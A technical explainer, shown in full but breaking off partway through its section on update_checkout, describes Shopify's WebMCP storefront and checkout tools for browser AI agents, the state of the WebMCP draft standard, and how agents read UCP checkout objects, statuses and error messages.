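# Shopify's WebMCP checkout tools for AI agents in the browser

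## What Shopify released in September 2026

Checkout WebMCP is a set of tools that let an AI agent in a person's web browser read, fill in and submit an online store's checkout page. Each tool is a named function, with a description and defined inputs, that the agent can call. The tools work on stores that run on Shopify, which sells merchants software to build and run a shop. Shopify released the first three tools, get_checkout, update_checkout and complete_checkout, on 28 September 2026.

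The get_checkout tool reads the current state of the checkout. The update_checkout tool changes it, for instance by entering an address or choosing a shipping option, and is the only one of the three tools that sets delivery and customer details. The complete_checkout tool places the order once the buyer, the person the agent shops for, has agreed. News accounts tend to describe the three tools together. McSaveney (2026), in *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on*, wrote that agents can now read a checkout, change the delivery address or shipping option, apply a discount code and place the order. That is accurate for the set, but it can leave the impression that each tool can change these details.

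Just before the release, agents had tools for searching a store, filling a cart and bringing the buyer to the checkout page, but none for completing the checkout. To enter an address or place the order, an agent had to look at the page and simulate clicks and typing, or leave those steps to the buyer. McSaveney says that agents could previously fill a cart and can now complete the purchase. This slightly overstates the change, since agents can also get through a Shopify checkout by simulating clicks, and in Shopify's own test they usually did.

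### Storefronts, checkouts and browser agents

Shopify's products include a website builder, a checkout, and software for tracking stock and orders. The merchant owns the shop. According to Shopify's developer guide, *Carts and checkout for agents*, the merchant remains the "merchant of record", the party that sells the goods to the buyer, even when an agent handles the purchase.

A buyer on a Shopify shop adds products to a cart in the storefront, then goes to the checkout to enter contact, delivery and payment details and place the order. The storefront and the checkout each have their own list of tools, so an agent that moves from one to the other has to request a new list from the browser.

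Storefronts also differ in who runs them. According to nekuda's *🚨 Breaking 🚨 Shopify Stores are Getting WebMCP*, the vast majority use themes written in Liquid, Shopify's template language, and Shopify hosts and renders every page. Some merchants who want more control build and host their own "headless" storefronts and use Shopify for the back end. Hydrogen is Shopify's open-source framework for building these. Shopify can add new tools to every Liquid storefront at once, whereas a headless merchant has to update the framework and deploy the new version.

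A browser agent is an AI system that acts for a person inside a web browser, on the same pages the person sees. As Matt Southern describes in Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*, the agent usually looks at a screenshot or the page layout, works out what each control does, and imitates a user's clicks and typing. A new button label, an unexpected pop-up or an unusual date picker can disrupt any of these steps. WebMCP, a proposed web standard, instead lets the page register tools with the browser for the agent to call. ChatGPT, for example, can call these tools in the browser built into its desktop app. OpenAI added the feature for eligible users on 25 August 2026, about a month before Shopify released its checkout tools.

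### Three ways for an agent to deal with a store

In Shopify's engineering article *Shipping WebMCP tools for storefronts and Checkout* (2026), Yoav Weiss describes three arrangements that Shopify supports, including one in which the agent works in the buyer's browser.

In the first, the agent calls the store's servers directly and needs no open web page. These servers often follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI systems to call tools over a network. Shopify's MCP server for the last stage of a purchase is called Checkout MCP. An agent running on its own server opens a checkout session, fills it in, and then either completes the purchase, if the store and the order allow it, or sends the buyer a link to finish on the merchant's site. The buyer may see little of the store. When someone shops inside a chat application, according to nekuda, the agent builds its own cart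 on Shopify's systems and the buyer gets a checkout link at the end.

The second arrangement is embedding, in which the agent's interface displays part of the store. Shopify's Embedded Checkout Protocol lets a developer put the merchant's checkout inside a chat window or an app. Microsoft's Copilot Checkout is an example. MediaPost's *Shopify, Google Co-Develop Agentic Shopping Standard* names Keen, Pura Vida and Kyte Baby among the merchants that use it.

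In the third arrangement, which Weiss calls co-browsing, the agent works alongside the buyer in a real browser session on the store's real pages. The browser may run on the buyer's computer or in a data centre, and the agent may do most of the work in the background until it needs the buyer's attention. Checkout WebMCP fits this arrangement because its tools act on the checkout open in the tab, and the changes appear on the page the buyer sees. With Checkout MCP, the agent instead creates a separate session and refers to it by an identifier. Both sets of tools return the same structured record of the checkout, in a format from the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard that Shopify developed with Google.

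Weiss thinks co-browsing is particularly important because it lets merchants keep their relationship with their customers and the look of their brand. In its guide for agent developers, however, Shopify recommends Checkout MCP, because an agent on a server does not depend on the buyer's browser and can complete checkouts wherever it runs. Shopify reserves Checkout WebMCP, which it released in September, for agents that already operate in the buyer's browser. These positions are compatible because merchants and developers want different things from an agent.

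### The storefront tools of July and August

The checkout tools extended an earlier set, which outsiders found before Shopify announced it. In mid-July 2026, nekuda, which makes a Chrome shopping extension, noticed a new script on Shopify storefronts. Its staff checked stores by hand, including Reebok, Steve Madden, Fenty Beauty and Salt & Straw, and found the same ten tools on every page of every store. Some tools failed on certain pages, which nekuda attributed to Shopify using the same set everywhere.

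Shopify announced the tools on 5 August in a changelog entry, *WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts* (2026). The entry has an effective date of 21 August, but its text describes the tools as "live today on every Liquid storefront". The text is more likely to be right, because nekuda had been calling the tools in working stores some weeks earlier. It is unclear what happened on 21 August, if anything.

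Shopify explained what each of the ten did in its developer documentation, *WebMCP tools*, which on 24 October still had the original list:

| Storefront tool | What it did |
|---|---|
| search_catalog | Searched the store's products, collections, articles and pages, and returned matching products with prices and availability |
| browse_store | Listed the store's collections, or the products in one of them |
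| get_product | Returned the details of a product, including which combinations of options were in stock |
| show_variant | Took the buyer to the product page for a particular version, such as one colour |
| get_cart | Returned the items in the cart, with quantities and totals |
| update_cart | Added items, removed them or changed quantities |
| cancel_cart | Emptied the cart |
| proceed_to_checkout | Checked that the cart was not empty, then took the buyer to the checkout |
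| manage_orders | Took the buyer to the order history, with a login first if necessary |
| search_shop_policies_and_faqs | Answered questions about matters such as returns, shipping and opening hours |

All of this happened in the buyer's own tab. If an agent added a pair of shoes, they appeared in the buyer's visible cart. If the store's theme opened a cart panel after each addition, the panel also opened when an agent added an item.

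None of the ten tools could complete a purchase. nekuda divided shopping tools into those that answer questions, those that steer the page, and those that move money or create a commitment that is hard to reverse, and it found none of the last kind in Shopify's set. The closest was proceed_to_checkout, which only opened the checkout page. This was still true in late August, after ChatGPT's browser had gained access to the tools. Ilya Grigorik, an engineer at Shopify, said ChatGPT could use them to browse a merchant's catalogue and assemble a cart, according to Search Engine Journal.

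### The checkout tools, September to December

Gil Greenberg, a product manager for Shopify's checkout, announced the next step in a LinkedIn article on 28 September. PYMNTS's *Shopify Opens Store Checkouts to AI Agents* (2026) reported the same day that browser agents could now check out at all of Shopify's eligible merchants. Several kinds of checkout were ineligible, such as those for business customers. Loupia's *Shopify ouvre son checkout aux agents IA dans le navigateur* (2026) noted that the release covered Shop Pay, Shopify's payment service, which stores a buyer's addresses and cards.

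Shopify announced the tools in its *Changelog* (2026), in a September entry headed "WebMCP support for checkout". In that entry, as quoted by McSaveney, Shopify states that the tools "don't expose a new API or require merchant configuration." An API, or application programming interface, is a set of requests that one program can send to another. Shopify added the tools to the checkout page that the buyer already had open, without creating a new way for programs to reach its servers. Merchants had nothing to install or switch on.

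McSaveney also argues that the timing was deliberate, because Amazon had begun to block Meta's shopping agent, Muse, from its store a week earlier. The dates give little support for this, since the work was probably well under way by then. Shopify had tools running in live storefronts by mid-July, and Weiss describes the checkout tools as a quick follow-up to them. Amazon's dispute with Meta may have drawn more attention to the release.

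Shopify has since added two checkout tools. 24matins' *Les agents IA passent à la caisse sur Shopify* (2026), published two days after the release, counted three. By 24 October the documentation also included navigate_to_storefront, which takes the tab from the checkout back to the shop. By 22 November it included a fifth, navigate_checkout, which moves between steps on an older type of checkout that spreads the buyer's details over three pages. Both additions are only for navigation, so update_checkout was still the only tool that changed delivery or customer details. Their release dates are unclear, and none of the dozens of changelog headlines in Shopify (2026) from October and the first three weeks of November announces either tool. One October headline concerns Shop MCP, which is easy to confuse with Checkout MCP but is a separate product for adding shopping and Shop Pay to any agent.

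Shopify changed the storefront tools over the same weeks. The version of 29 November, retitled *Web MCP tools*, lists twelve. ask_business now handles questions about store policies. The new create_cart starts a cart when the buyer has none, and get_ucp_profile returns a description of the services that a store offers to agents. In October an agent could use update_cart to add one item to the existing cart. By late November the agent had to send the complete list of items it wanted, and the tool removed anything missing from that list. A developer who still followed the October description in December could accidentally remove items from a buyer's cart.

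In Weiss's article, published on 1 December, Shopify dates the storefront tools to August and the checkout tools to September, which matches the changelog. Shopify also describes the problems its engineers had running the tools and the changes they would like to see.

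## How WebMCP lets a web page offer tools to an agent

WebMCP adds a small set of functions to the browser. A web page uses some of them to register tools, and an agent uses others to find and call those tools. Both use the functions through JavaScript, the programming language that runs inside web pages. Shopify writes the tools for its own storefronts and checkouts, but WebMCP works the same way on any site.

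### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a shop wants agents to be able to look up delivery dates. Its page could register a tool like this one, an invented example that is not part of Shopify's set:

```js
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "get_delivery_dates",
  description: "Look up delivery dates for a postcode. Does not change the order.",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
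    properties: { postcode: { type: "string" } },
    required: ["postcode"]
  },
  annotations: { readOnlyHint: true },
  execute: async ({ postcode }) => {
    const dates = await findDeliveryDates(postcode);
    return JSON.stringify({ dates });
  }
});
```

The first line calls registerTool, and "await" makes the script wait until the browser has added the tool to its list. The name identifies the tool, and the AI model behind the agent uses the description to decide when to call it. The inputSchema lines use JSON Schema, a notation for describing structured data, to define a single input, a postcode, which must be text and which the agent must provide. When an agent calls the tool, the code in the execute lines passes the postcode to findDeliveryDates, which stands for a function the shop already has, and returns the dates as JSON, a text format for structured data.

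The annotations line is optional. Its readOnlyHint marks a tool that changes nothing. Google's developer reference, *Imperative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026), also describes a consequentialHint for actions such as booking a flight or transferring money. A browser or agent can respond to that hint by asking the person to confirm. The site's developer chooses the hints, and a wrong one does not stop the tool from running.

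An agent in Chrome 153 could then call the tool with this code:

```js
const tools = await document.modelContext.getTools();
const tool = tools.find(t => t.name === "get_delivery_dates");
const reply = await document.modelContext.executeTool(
  tool, JSON.stringify({ postcode: "6011" })
);
if (reply !== null) console.log(JSON.parse(reply));
```

The first line gets the list of tools from the browser, and the second picks one by name. The next three lines call the tool, using JSON.stringify to turn the input into text. The last line checks that a result came back, turns it from text into data and prints it.

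A real agent should match more than a tool's name. Shopify tells developers to also check the tool's origin, meaning the site that registered it, and its window, meaning the page or frame it came from. A frame is a smaller page inside the main one, and it may belong to another site. By default, getTools() leaves out tools from other sites' frames. To include them, the agent's code has to name the other site, and that site must have exposed the tool to the page where the agent's code runs. The main page also has to allow the frame to register tools.

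The conversion to text is temporary. In Chrome 153, an agent that passes an ordinary JavaScript object gets the error "Failed to parse input arguments". According to Shopify's documentation from late November, Google plans to accept objects in Chrome 155 and deprecate the text form. Klepper and Beaufort's reference, last updated on 16 October, already shows the object form, so a developer who copies its example will get the error in Chrome 153. A browser test on Searchfox, a site for searching Firefox's source code, also expects an object and treats a plain string as an error. An agent that has to run in both Chrome 153 and Chrome 155 needs code for each.

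When an agent calls a tool, the browser runs the tool's code inside the page, so the code has access to the buyer's login, cart and open checkout. Shopify's tools do not accept a login token as an input. What an agent can do depends on the page, the buyer's session and the state of the checkout. The browser returns the result to the agent. The three original checkout tools return the UCP checkout object, or an error object if the call fails, while the storefront tools return a text summary and the data. The agent can cancel a call that is still running.

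### Why the list changes at the checkout

Tools belong to the page that registered them. When the buyer moves from the storefront to the checkout, the browser loads a new page, so the storefront's tools disappear and the checkout page registers its own. An agent still using the earlier list would try to search the catalogue, which the checkout page does not offer, and would miss update_checkout.

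A site can add or remove tools at any time while a page is open. The browser signals these changes with an event called toolchange. An agent's code can listen for this event and call getTools() again to get the updated list. Since Chrome 153, removing a tool no longer interrupts a call that is already running.

An event listener in the page's own code disappears when that page closes, so Shopify tells developers to also refresh the tool list after every navigation, especially after a call to proceed_to_checkout or navigate_to_storefront. If the new list has no checkout tools, the agent should let the buyer finish on the page.

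Navigation can also make a call return null. The tool's code runs in the page, so it cannot return a result if the browser leaves the page first. The agent then gets null from executeTool(), even though the tool may have worked. An agent that treats null as a failure could repeat an action that already went through, so it is safer to read the new page and its tools to see what happened before trying again.

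### What WebMCP shares with MCP

WebMCP takes its name from MCP, which Anthropic developed. It borrows MCP's idea of a tool with a name, description and input schema, but replaces the messages between an AI application and a server with function calls in the browser. *WebMCP*, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft specification, compares a page with tools to an MCP server whose code runs in the page instead of on a backend.

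The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because an MCP server can also offer files, other data and ready-made prompts, whereas WebMCP covers only tools. The Technical Architecture Group (TAG) of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops many web standards, reviews new proposals. In *Incubation* (2026), the record of its WebMCP review, the TAG objects that the name implies a relationship with MCP that hardly exists, and suggests something like "Tools" instead.

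When a page provides the tools instead of a server, they can use the buyer's existing session, so the site does not need a separate login for the agent. The buyer can also take over from the agent at any point. But an agent has to open a site to learn whether it has any tools (Chrome for Developers, 2026). To compare prices at twenty shops with WebMCP, an agent would have to load pages from all twenty, whereas with a server it can send requests without loading any pages. Google designed WebMCP mainly for a local browser with a person present, although the tools may work in a browser that runs without a visible window.

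The shared name has caused some worry about whether MCP will last. W3C (2025) recorded in its December 2025 minutes that this had been the TAG's "loudest concern" a month earlier. Anthropic has since moved the protocol to a neutral body, the Agentic AI Foundation. The concern matters less for WebMCP than one might expect from the name, because a page's tools do not depend on MCP's messages.

### Who drafts the standard and who supports it

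Nolan, Walderman and Lee (2025), all at Microsoft, published an early proposal, *Web Model Context API*, in July 2025. Google and Microsoft now develop WebMCP together in the W3C's Web Machine Learning Community Group. Brosset (2026) stresses in *WebMCP updates, clarifications, and next steps* that WebMCP is not a single company's project. The specification is a draft report from the group, not a W3C standard, and it is not on the W3C's formal track to become one. According to minutes from W3C (2026), the group decided in May 2026 to seek early reviews of the design's architecture, security and privacy.

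The interface has changed several times since sites began using it. *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) reports that the group dropped two functions in March, replaced the original way of removing tools some weeks later, and moved the interface from the browser's `navigator` object to `document`. Tutorials from early 2026 therefore often contain code that no longer works.

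Chrome offers WebMCP through an origin trial, a time-limited programme that lets websites use an experimental feature with real visitors. Chrome for Developers (2026) announced the trial on 9 June, beginning with Chrome 149. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, planned to run the trial through version 156 and estimated that WebMCP would ship as a regular feature in version 157, though Google could still change the schedule. Yoav Weiss of Shopify told the TAG in August that Shopify's storefront tools depend on origin trials in Chrome and related browsers. If the trial ended before WebMCP shipped, the tools would probably stop working in ordinary copies of Chrome.

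Other browser makers are less committed. WebKit, the project behind Apple's Safari browser, opposes WebMCP. Grigsby (2026), in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*, reported on 15 June that the Safari team had formally stated its opposition the week before. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is more sympathetic but has not settled its position. A participant in a June meeting of the TAG described Mozilla as interested and watching. In August, Dominic Farolino of Google, who works on the specification, wrote that Mozilla agreed that agents seemed to need something beyond HTML, the markup that describes a page's contents (Farolino, 2026). Farolino added that Mozilla specifically supported tools written in JavaScript, though it had opinions on their design. Farolino advocates WebMCP, so this account is not an endorsement from Mozilla. In October, Farolino said Google was still working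 on the changes it needed to win Mozilla's support. The unofficial guide *WebMCP* still listed Firefox's position as under discussion on 5 November.

WebKit's opposition alone could prevent universal browser support for WebMCP. The *document.modelContext* entry in web-platform-dx's catalogue of web features rates WebMCP in its current form as very unlikely to reach Baseline, a label for features that all major browsers support.

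### Does WebMCP duplicate what the page already provides?

WebKit's main objection concerns accessibility. HTML can already identify a button, a heading or a field's label. Where HTML isn't enough, developers can add ARIA attributes, which describe parts of a page to screen readers and other assistive technology. Many browser agents read the same information.

Hidde's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* quotes WebKit's view that when a page is hard for an agent to use, this shared description has a gap. WebKit thinks the site should close the gap in HTML and ARIA, which would also help people with disabilities, while a second description written as JavaScript tools would help only the agent. WebKit also doubts that tools are as reliable as their supporters expect, because the model still has to choose a tool from a description in ordinary language, and nothing guarantees that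 the tool's behavior matches that description.

Marcos Cáceres, a TAG member who also contributed to WebKit's position, gave the group an example. A developer demonstrating WebMCP had written an input's minimum and maximum values into the instructions for the model. HTML already has attributes for such limits, and they would have worked for everyone. This small case shows how a developer might improve the tool and neglect the form.

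Others share the concern but don't always propose the same remedy. Gustafson, in *WebMCP Should Prioritize People over Agents*, wants to improve the layers that people and agents already share. Valkhof (2026), in *WebMCP is an exciting feature built for the wrong target*, likes the idea of simple, clearly defined functions but objects that only agents can use them, and wants the browser to show a page's tools to people too, in a bar of page features.

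WebMCP's supporters reply that HTML describes controls, while an agent needs to carry out tasks. Weiss argued that even if the standards bodies spent years defining the meaning of an "add to cart" button, most of Shopify's storefront tools would have no equivalent in HTML, and a site outside retail would need completely different tools. Idan Levin of nekuda wrote that adding named actions with defined inputs and results to HTML would amount to much the same thing as WebMCP, built into the page's markup.

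Farolino pointed out that Mac apps are known for good accessibility, yet Apple's assistant, Siri, operates them through App Intents, where developers declare actions much as they do in WebMCP. This weakens Apple's case, though it does not show that better HTML would fail on the web.

Farolino also cited origin trial figures showing that, by early August, sites had registered JavaScript tools about 172 million times, compared with about 20,000 registrations for a version of WebMCP that turns existing HTML forms into tools. Shopify was already putting ten JavaScript tools on every storefront page, so a few large companies may account for most of the total. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence of developers' preferences than it seems.

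The form-based version comes closest to a compromise. The site adds a few attributes to an ordinary form, and the browser builds the tool's schema from the form's fields. Osman points out that this keeps the tool consistent with what the buyer sees. Some TAG members want the group to finish this version before Chrome ships the JavaScript one. Farolino answers that many tasks do not fit a form, such as filtering a list or adding a layer in a picture editor.

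The objection is stronger for Shopify's checkout than for its storefront, because a checkout consists largely of form fields, and good HTML can already identify an address or email field. However, a store has no standard way in HTML to tell an agent that the buyer must personally approve or enter something before the order can go ahead. In its December article, Shopify calls this missing piece a "structured contract" and cites its absence as a reason to use tools at the checkout.

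The code itself involves less duplication. Chromium's engineers acknowledged that sites might have to rebuild functions they already have, but hoped that most tools would be thin layers over existing code. Shopify's cart tools work this way, calling the same functions that apps use to change a cart. Shopify still has to write and maintain the descriptions and schemas, which only agents use.

The TAG had not reached a verdict when it commented on WebMCP on 26 October. It recognised that WebMCP could make agents faster and less error-prone, but worried about a "web for agents" that people could no longer use in the normal way. Some members feared that developers would lose a reason to build accessible sites. The group also noted that results still depend on the model and the wording of the tools, particularly with small models that may not handle the language of the descriptions. Shopify's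 Weiss, by contrast, expects clear tools to let simple models, perhaps running on the buyer's own device, do work that now needs a much larger model.

### What Shopify wants to change

After running tools in live stores for about four months, Shopify's engineers proposed changes to WebMCP in the article of 1 December. Weiss had already described several gaps on 12 October. *Why WebMCP matters* (Weiss, 2026) reports that the group had settled two early questions by then, agreeing that a site can decide which frames may register tools and that the tools should be open to agents built into the browser, in extensions and running inside a page.

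One question that Weiss said the group still had to answer was how a site could get an explicit signal from the human user. The agent makes the tool call, so the call alone does not prove that the buyer wanted it. This matters much more when an agent places an order than when it searches for shoes.

Weiss also expected tools to gain output schemas soon. These would let an agent know the form of a result before calling the tool. The example above has only an input schema, which defines what an agent may send. Shopify's checkout tools already return a format that UCP defines, so output schemas would probably help most on sites without a shared format.

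Sites also need a way to monitor how well the tools work for buyers, and developers need a realistic way to test them. Developers can already run their tools against a plain AI model, but commercial agents add their own instructions, software and security checks. Weiss knew of no way to run a site's tests against these agents. A checkout tool could therefore pass all of Shopify's tests and still fail because a buyer's agent refuses to call it.

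Weiss disagrees with WebKit about whether a site should know that an agent is present. WebKit regards agents as a kind of assistive technology and wants them to be invisible to sites, partly to prevent abuse. A WebMCP call reveals the agent to the site, which could then treat the buyer worse. Weiss answers that sites can already do this with their bot detection systems. Weiss thinks the greater danger is that a site mistakes a buyer's agent for an unwanted bot and blocks it, and hopes that Web Bot Auth, a method for signing automated requests, will help sites recognise agents they can trust.

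## How get_checkout tells the agent what an order still needs

The get_checkout tool returns a structured record of the checkout open in the buyer's tab. The record includes the items, prices, delivery choices and buyer details, and lists anything that is missing or blocks the order. An agent should call the tool when the buyer arrives at the checkout and again whenever something may have changed.

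`get_checkout` needs no information from the agent, so the agent passes an empty object, written `'{}'` in Chrome 153. But the tool of the same name for agents on a server requires a checkout's identifier and a link to the agent's profile, according to Shopify's *Checkout MCP*. If the buyer has checkouts open in two browser tabs, the agent selects one by calling the tool in that checkout's tab.

### The Universal Commerce Protocol

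The record follows UCP, which defines how a "platform" (which can be an AI agent or an app) and a "business" (the merchant) exchange data about a purchase. Companies other than Shopify also use UCP. Salesforce's *Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) Integration* lets merchants on Salesforce's software sell through any compatible platform, beginning with Google. A developer could therefore reuse much of the code for reading a Shopify store's UCP checkout at other stores that use UCP, although those stores may not offer tools in the browser.

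The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) has a core for what most purchases have in common and extensions for the rest. Delivery is an extension because some purchases, such as file downloads, don't need it. The standard is still changing. It had stable releases dated 11 January, 23 January and 8 April 2026, and Shopify's examples now use a version dated 25 August. Each checkout object includes the date of its UCP version, so an agent can tell which rules apply.

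### What the checkout object contains

A checkout object is the record of a single checkout. This is a shortened version of an example that Shopify gives for Checkout MCP, which uses the same object:

```json
{
  "status": "incomplete",
  "buyer": { "email": "buyer@example.com" },
  "line_items": [
    { "quantity": 2, "item": { "title": "Cotton sweater", "price": 8900 } }
  ],
  "fulfillment": {},
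  "currency": "USD",
  "totals": [{ "type": "subtotal", "amount": 17800 }],
  "messages": [
    {
      "type": "warning",
      "code": "missing_shipping_address",
      "path": "$.fulfillment",
      "content": "Shipping address is required"
    }
  ]
}
```

The buyer wants two sweaters and has given an email address but no delivery address. The main fields of a checkout object are:

| Field | Contents |
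|---|---|
| line_items | The items, with a price, quantity and totals for each |
| currency | A three-letter code, such as USD |
| totals | The subtotal, discounts, delivery, tax, fees and final total |
| fulfillment | Delivery addresses, pickup locations, packages and delivery options |
| buyer | The buyer's name, email address and phone number |
| payment | Payment methods, described without card numbers |
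| status | The stage that the checkout has reached |
| messages | Problems to fix and notices for the buyer |
| links | The store's privacy policy, terms of service and similar pages |
| expires_at | When the checkout expires, which is six hours after its creation if the store gives no time |
| order | The order's number and link, once the buyer has bought the items |

The Universal Commerce Protocol's *Checkout Capability* requires only five of the fields in this table: line_items, currency, totals, status and links. The agent's code has to work when any of the others is missing.

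Some checkouts also need information that UCP has no standard field for, such as a personal customs code for a parcel to South Korea. Shopify handles this information with an extension called declared fields. The agent reads the definition of each extra field and asks the buyer for the value.

### Prices and totals

UCP gives amounts in the currency's smallest unit, so a price of 8900 in US dollars means 8,900 cents, or $89.00. The agent has to read the currency field before it interprets the number, because currencies have different numbers of decimal places. The same 8900 means ¥8,900 in yen, which has no decimal places, and 8.900 dinars in Kuwaiti dinars, which have three.

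In the example, the subtotal of 17800 is $178.00 for two sweaters. It includes no delivery charge or tax because the order does not yet have a delivery address. In Shopify's version of the same purchase with a Brooklyn address, delivery adds $5.00 and tax adds $14.66, for a total of $197.66. An agent that gave the buyer the subtotal as the final price would understate it by almost $20.

A draft of the Universal Commerce Protocol tells agents to show every line of the totals in the sequence the store uses and not to replace the store's figures with their own. The agent may add up the lines as a check. If the sum doesn't match the total, the agent must not complete the purchase on its own and should ask the buyer to review it. The draft also requires a final total in every checkout object, but Shopify's example of a checkout without an address has only the subtotal. Until a total appears, an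 agent should treat the price as provisional.

An agent can easily misread the quantity of goods sold by weight, because UCP lets a store express it in small steps, such as hundredths of a pound. In one of UCP's examples, bananas cost 79 cents a pound and the quantity is 150, meaning 1.50 pounds. The correct price is $1.19, but an agent that multiplied 79 by 150 would get $118.50. The store includes the total for each line, so the agent doesn't need to calculate it.

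### Delivery choices

The fulfillment field has several layers because one order can include several packages. The top layer contains methods, such as shipping or store pickup. Each method lists the items it covers, the possible destinations and one or more groups, which are the packages the store plans to prepare. Each group has its own delivery options, and the selected_option_id field identifies the current choice.

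An example in the Universal Commerce Protocol's *Fulfillment Extension* has a shirt and trousers in one package. The buyer can pay $5 for standard shipping, arriving on 12 to 15 December, or $10 for express shipping, arriving on 10 or 11 December. The store has set selected_option_id to "standard". If the buyer asks for the parcel by the 11th, the agent can tell from these dates that only express shipping will arrive in time and select it with update_checkout.

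Each option has a title, a price and often a short description, so an agent can present it without knowing anything about the carrier. Under UCP, the buyer chooses between shipping and pickup, and agents should present every method the store returns. Agents may reorder the options, such as by putting the fastest first, but must keep each option with its package. Otherwise, a buyer with two packages could think that one express charge covered both.

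In the sweater example, the fulfillment field is empty. The agent can't offer delivery options until the store has an address.

### What each status means

The store sets the status, and the agent reads it to decide what to do next:

| Status | Meaning | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| incomplete | Information is missing or something needs fixing | Read the messages and correct what it can with update_checkout |
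| requires_escalation | The store needs the buyer to enter or review something | Fix any problems it can, then let the buyer act on the page |
| ready_for_complete | The store has everything it needs | Get the buyer's confirmation and call complete_checkout, or let the buyer place the order |
| complete_in_progress | The store is processing the order | Wait, then call get_checkout again |
| completed | The store has accepted the order | Read the order details and tell the buyer |

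Most checkouts start with the status incomplete. Once the store has all the information it needs, the status changes to ready_for_complete. If the store needs something the agent can't supply through the tools, the status changes to requires_escalation. The buyer may then finish the purchase on the page, which changes the status to completed. Or the buyer may provide only the missing information, and the checkout can then return to incomplete and continue.

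This is a handoff, when the agent must stop and let the buyer act. With Checkout MCP, the agent sends the buyer the link in the `continue_url` field. With Checkout WebMCP, the buyer is already on the right page and can log in to Shop Pay, pass a payment check or review the order in the same tab.

The status ready_for_complete does not guarantee that the purchase will succeed. Under UCP, a call to complete_checkout can still return an incomplete checkout, for instance if an item has sold out in the meantime. A UCP extension can also keep a checkout incomplete until someone finishes a separate task. In one example, a store provisionally takes 10% off for a student, then keeps the checkout incomplete until the buyer proves their student status or the agent withdraws the claim.

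UCP has a sixth status, canceled, for a checkout that someone has canceled or has expired. Checkout WebMCP has no tool for canceling, and Shopify states that its checkouts never have this status. An agent that waits for the canceled status before telling the buyer that a checkout has expired would wait forever. If the buyer decides against the purchase, the agent can stop or take the tab back to the storefront.

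### How the messages explain a problem

When the status is incomplete, the agent needs the messages list to find out which information is missing. Each message has a type (error, warning or info) and text for a person to read. A code identifies the problem for software. Many messages also have a path, which shows where the problem is in the checkout object.

In the sweater example, the code is `missing_shipping_address` and the path is `$.fulfillment`. The dollar sign stands for the whole checkout object, so the path points to its delivery field. The agent should get the address from the buyer, or use one the buyer has already provided, and send it with `update_checkout`. That tool also returns a checkout object, so the agent can see right away whether the message is still there.

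In another Shopify example, the buyer's address has no postal code. The error code is now address_invalid, and the path points to the postal_code field in the first destination of the first delivery method. The agent can therefore ask the buyer for only the postal code.

Errors can also have a severity, which indicates who can fix the problem. UCP defines four:

- **recoverable:** the agent can fix the problem, for example by correcting the format of a phone number.
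- **requires_buyer_input:** the store needs information that the agent can't send, such as a choice of delivery window on a page where only the buyer can make it.
- **requires_buyer_review:** the information is complete, but the buyer has to approve something, such as an unusually expensive order.
- **unrecoverable:** the checkout doesn't exist or can't continue, so the agent has to start again or pass the purchase to the buyer.

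A checkout can have several of these at once. UCP gives an example with a badly formatted phone number, a delivery window to choose and an extra check on orders above $500. The agent should first correct the phone number, send the update and read the new messages. It should turn to the buyer for the delivery window and the check only after that, so the buyer doesn't have to stop for a problem the agent could have fixed.

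UCP's sample procedure for agents keeps only messages of type error, then sorts them by severity. It would drop Shopify's missing-address message, which is a warning and has no severity. An agent that followed the procedure would see an incomplete checkout with no errors and might not know what to do. The address_invalid example is an error but also lacks a severity. It is safer to read every message while the status is incomplete, and to use the code and path when the severity is missing.

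UCP requires a store that returns requires_escalation to include at least one message explaining that the buyer has to enter or review something. Shopify's examples also depart from this rule, since two of them have the status requires_escalation and an empty messages list. These examples may be simplified, but an agent that sees this combination in a real checkout should still hand the page to the buyer.

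An agent may be unable to fix even a recoverable error with the checkout tools. UCP recommends this severity for out_of_stock, among other common errors, because an agent can usually remove or replace the item. In Checkout WebMCP, however, update_checkout ignores changes to the items, so the agent would have to return to the storefront to change the cart, or ask the buyer to do it.

Some warnings need no correction but still matter to the buyer. One UCP example is a jar of nut butter with an allergen warning for tree nuts. An agent must show such a warning beside the product and must not hide it. An agent that can't display the warning this way must send the buyer to the merchant's own page. A buyer who leaves the agent to work in the background may never look at the checkout, so the agent should mention the warning before asking for approval.

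### Reading the checkout again after the buyer acts

get_checkout returns an object that describes the checkout at the moment of the call. If the buyer then logs in to Shop Pay, changes the address or chooses faster delivery, the agent's copy is out of date. The delivery options, tax and total may have changed.

Shopify tells agents to call get_checkout again and refresh the tool list after every handoff. The new call matters even if the buyer stays on the same page, because editing an address doesn't necessarily trigger a toolchange event.

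Because update_checkout replaces existing details with the ones it receives, an agent that sends an address from an earlier copy of the checkout could overwrite one that the buyer has just corrected. An agent using old data could also ask the buyer to approve a total that no longer applies.

### What the tool returns after an order

After a purchase, Shopify takes the buyer to a Thank you page, where get_checkout returns the order receipt. In the shared UCP format, a completed checkout includes an order field with the order's identifier and a link to the order on the merchant's site. The field may also include a label, such as an order number the buyer would recognise.

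Once the status is `completed`, Shopify advises agents to treat the `order` field as confirmation of the purchase, because the other fields can vary. An agent can't conclude from a delivery price or an item list alone that the store accepted the order. While the status is `complete_in_progress`, the `order` field is absent, and the agent should check again before telling the buyer the purchase succeeded.

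The receipt is particularly useful when the agent did not see the purchase happen. The buyer may have pressed the order button during a handoff, or the page may have changed before complete_checkout could return a result. The agent can call get_checkout on the Thank you page to confirm the purchase and avoid ordering the same items twice.

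## How update_checkout sets delivery and customer details

The update_checkout tool enters or changes details in the checkout that is open in the buyer's tab. An agent calls it when get_checkout shows that something is missing, or when the buyer wants a change, such as faster delivery. Shopify lists five groups of details that the tool can set:

| Group | What the agent can send |
|---|---|
| Buyer contact | The buyer's name, email address and phone number |
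| Fulfillment | The delivery method, the address and the chosen delivery option |
| Discount codes | The codes the buyer wants to use |
| Declared fields | Extra information that a particular order needs, such as a customs code |
| Payment | A choice of payment method, but not a new card number |

The agent supplies the buyer's choices, and the store fills in the details that depend on them. UCP (2026) states that the business provides most of the delivery fields, based on the type of delivery and the address. An agent can therefore choose express shipping but can't set its price.

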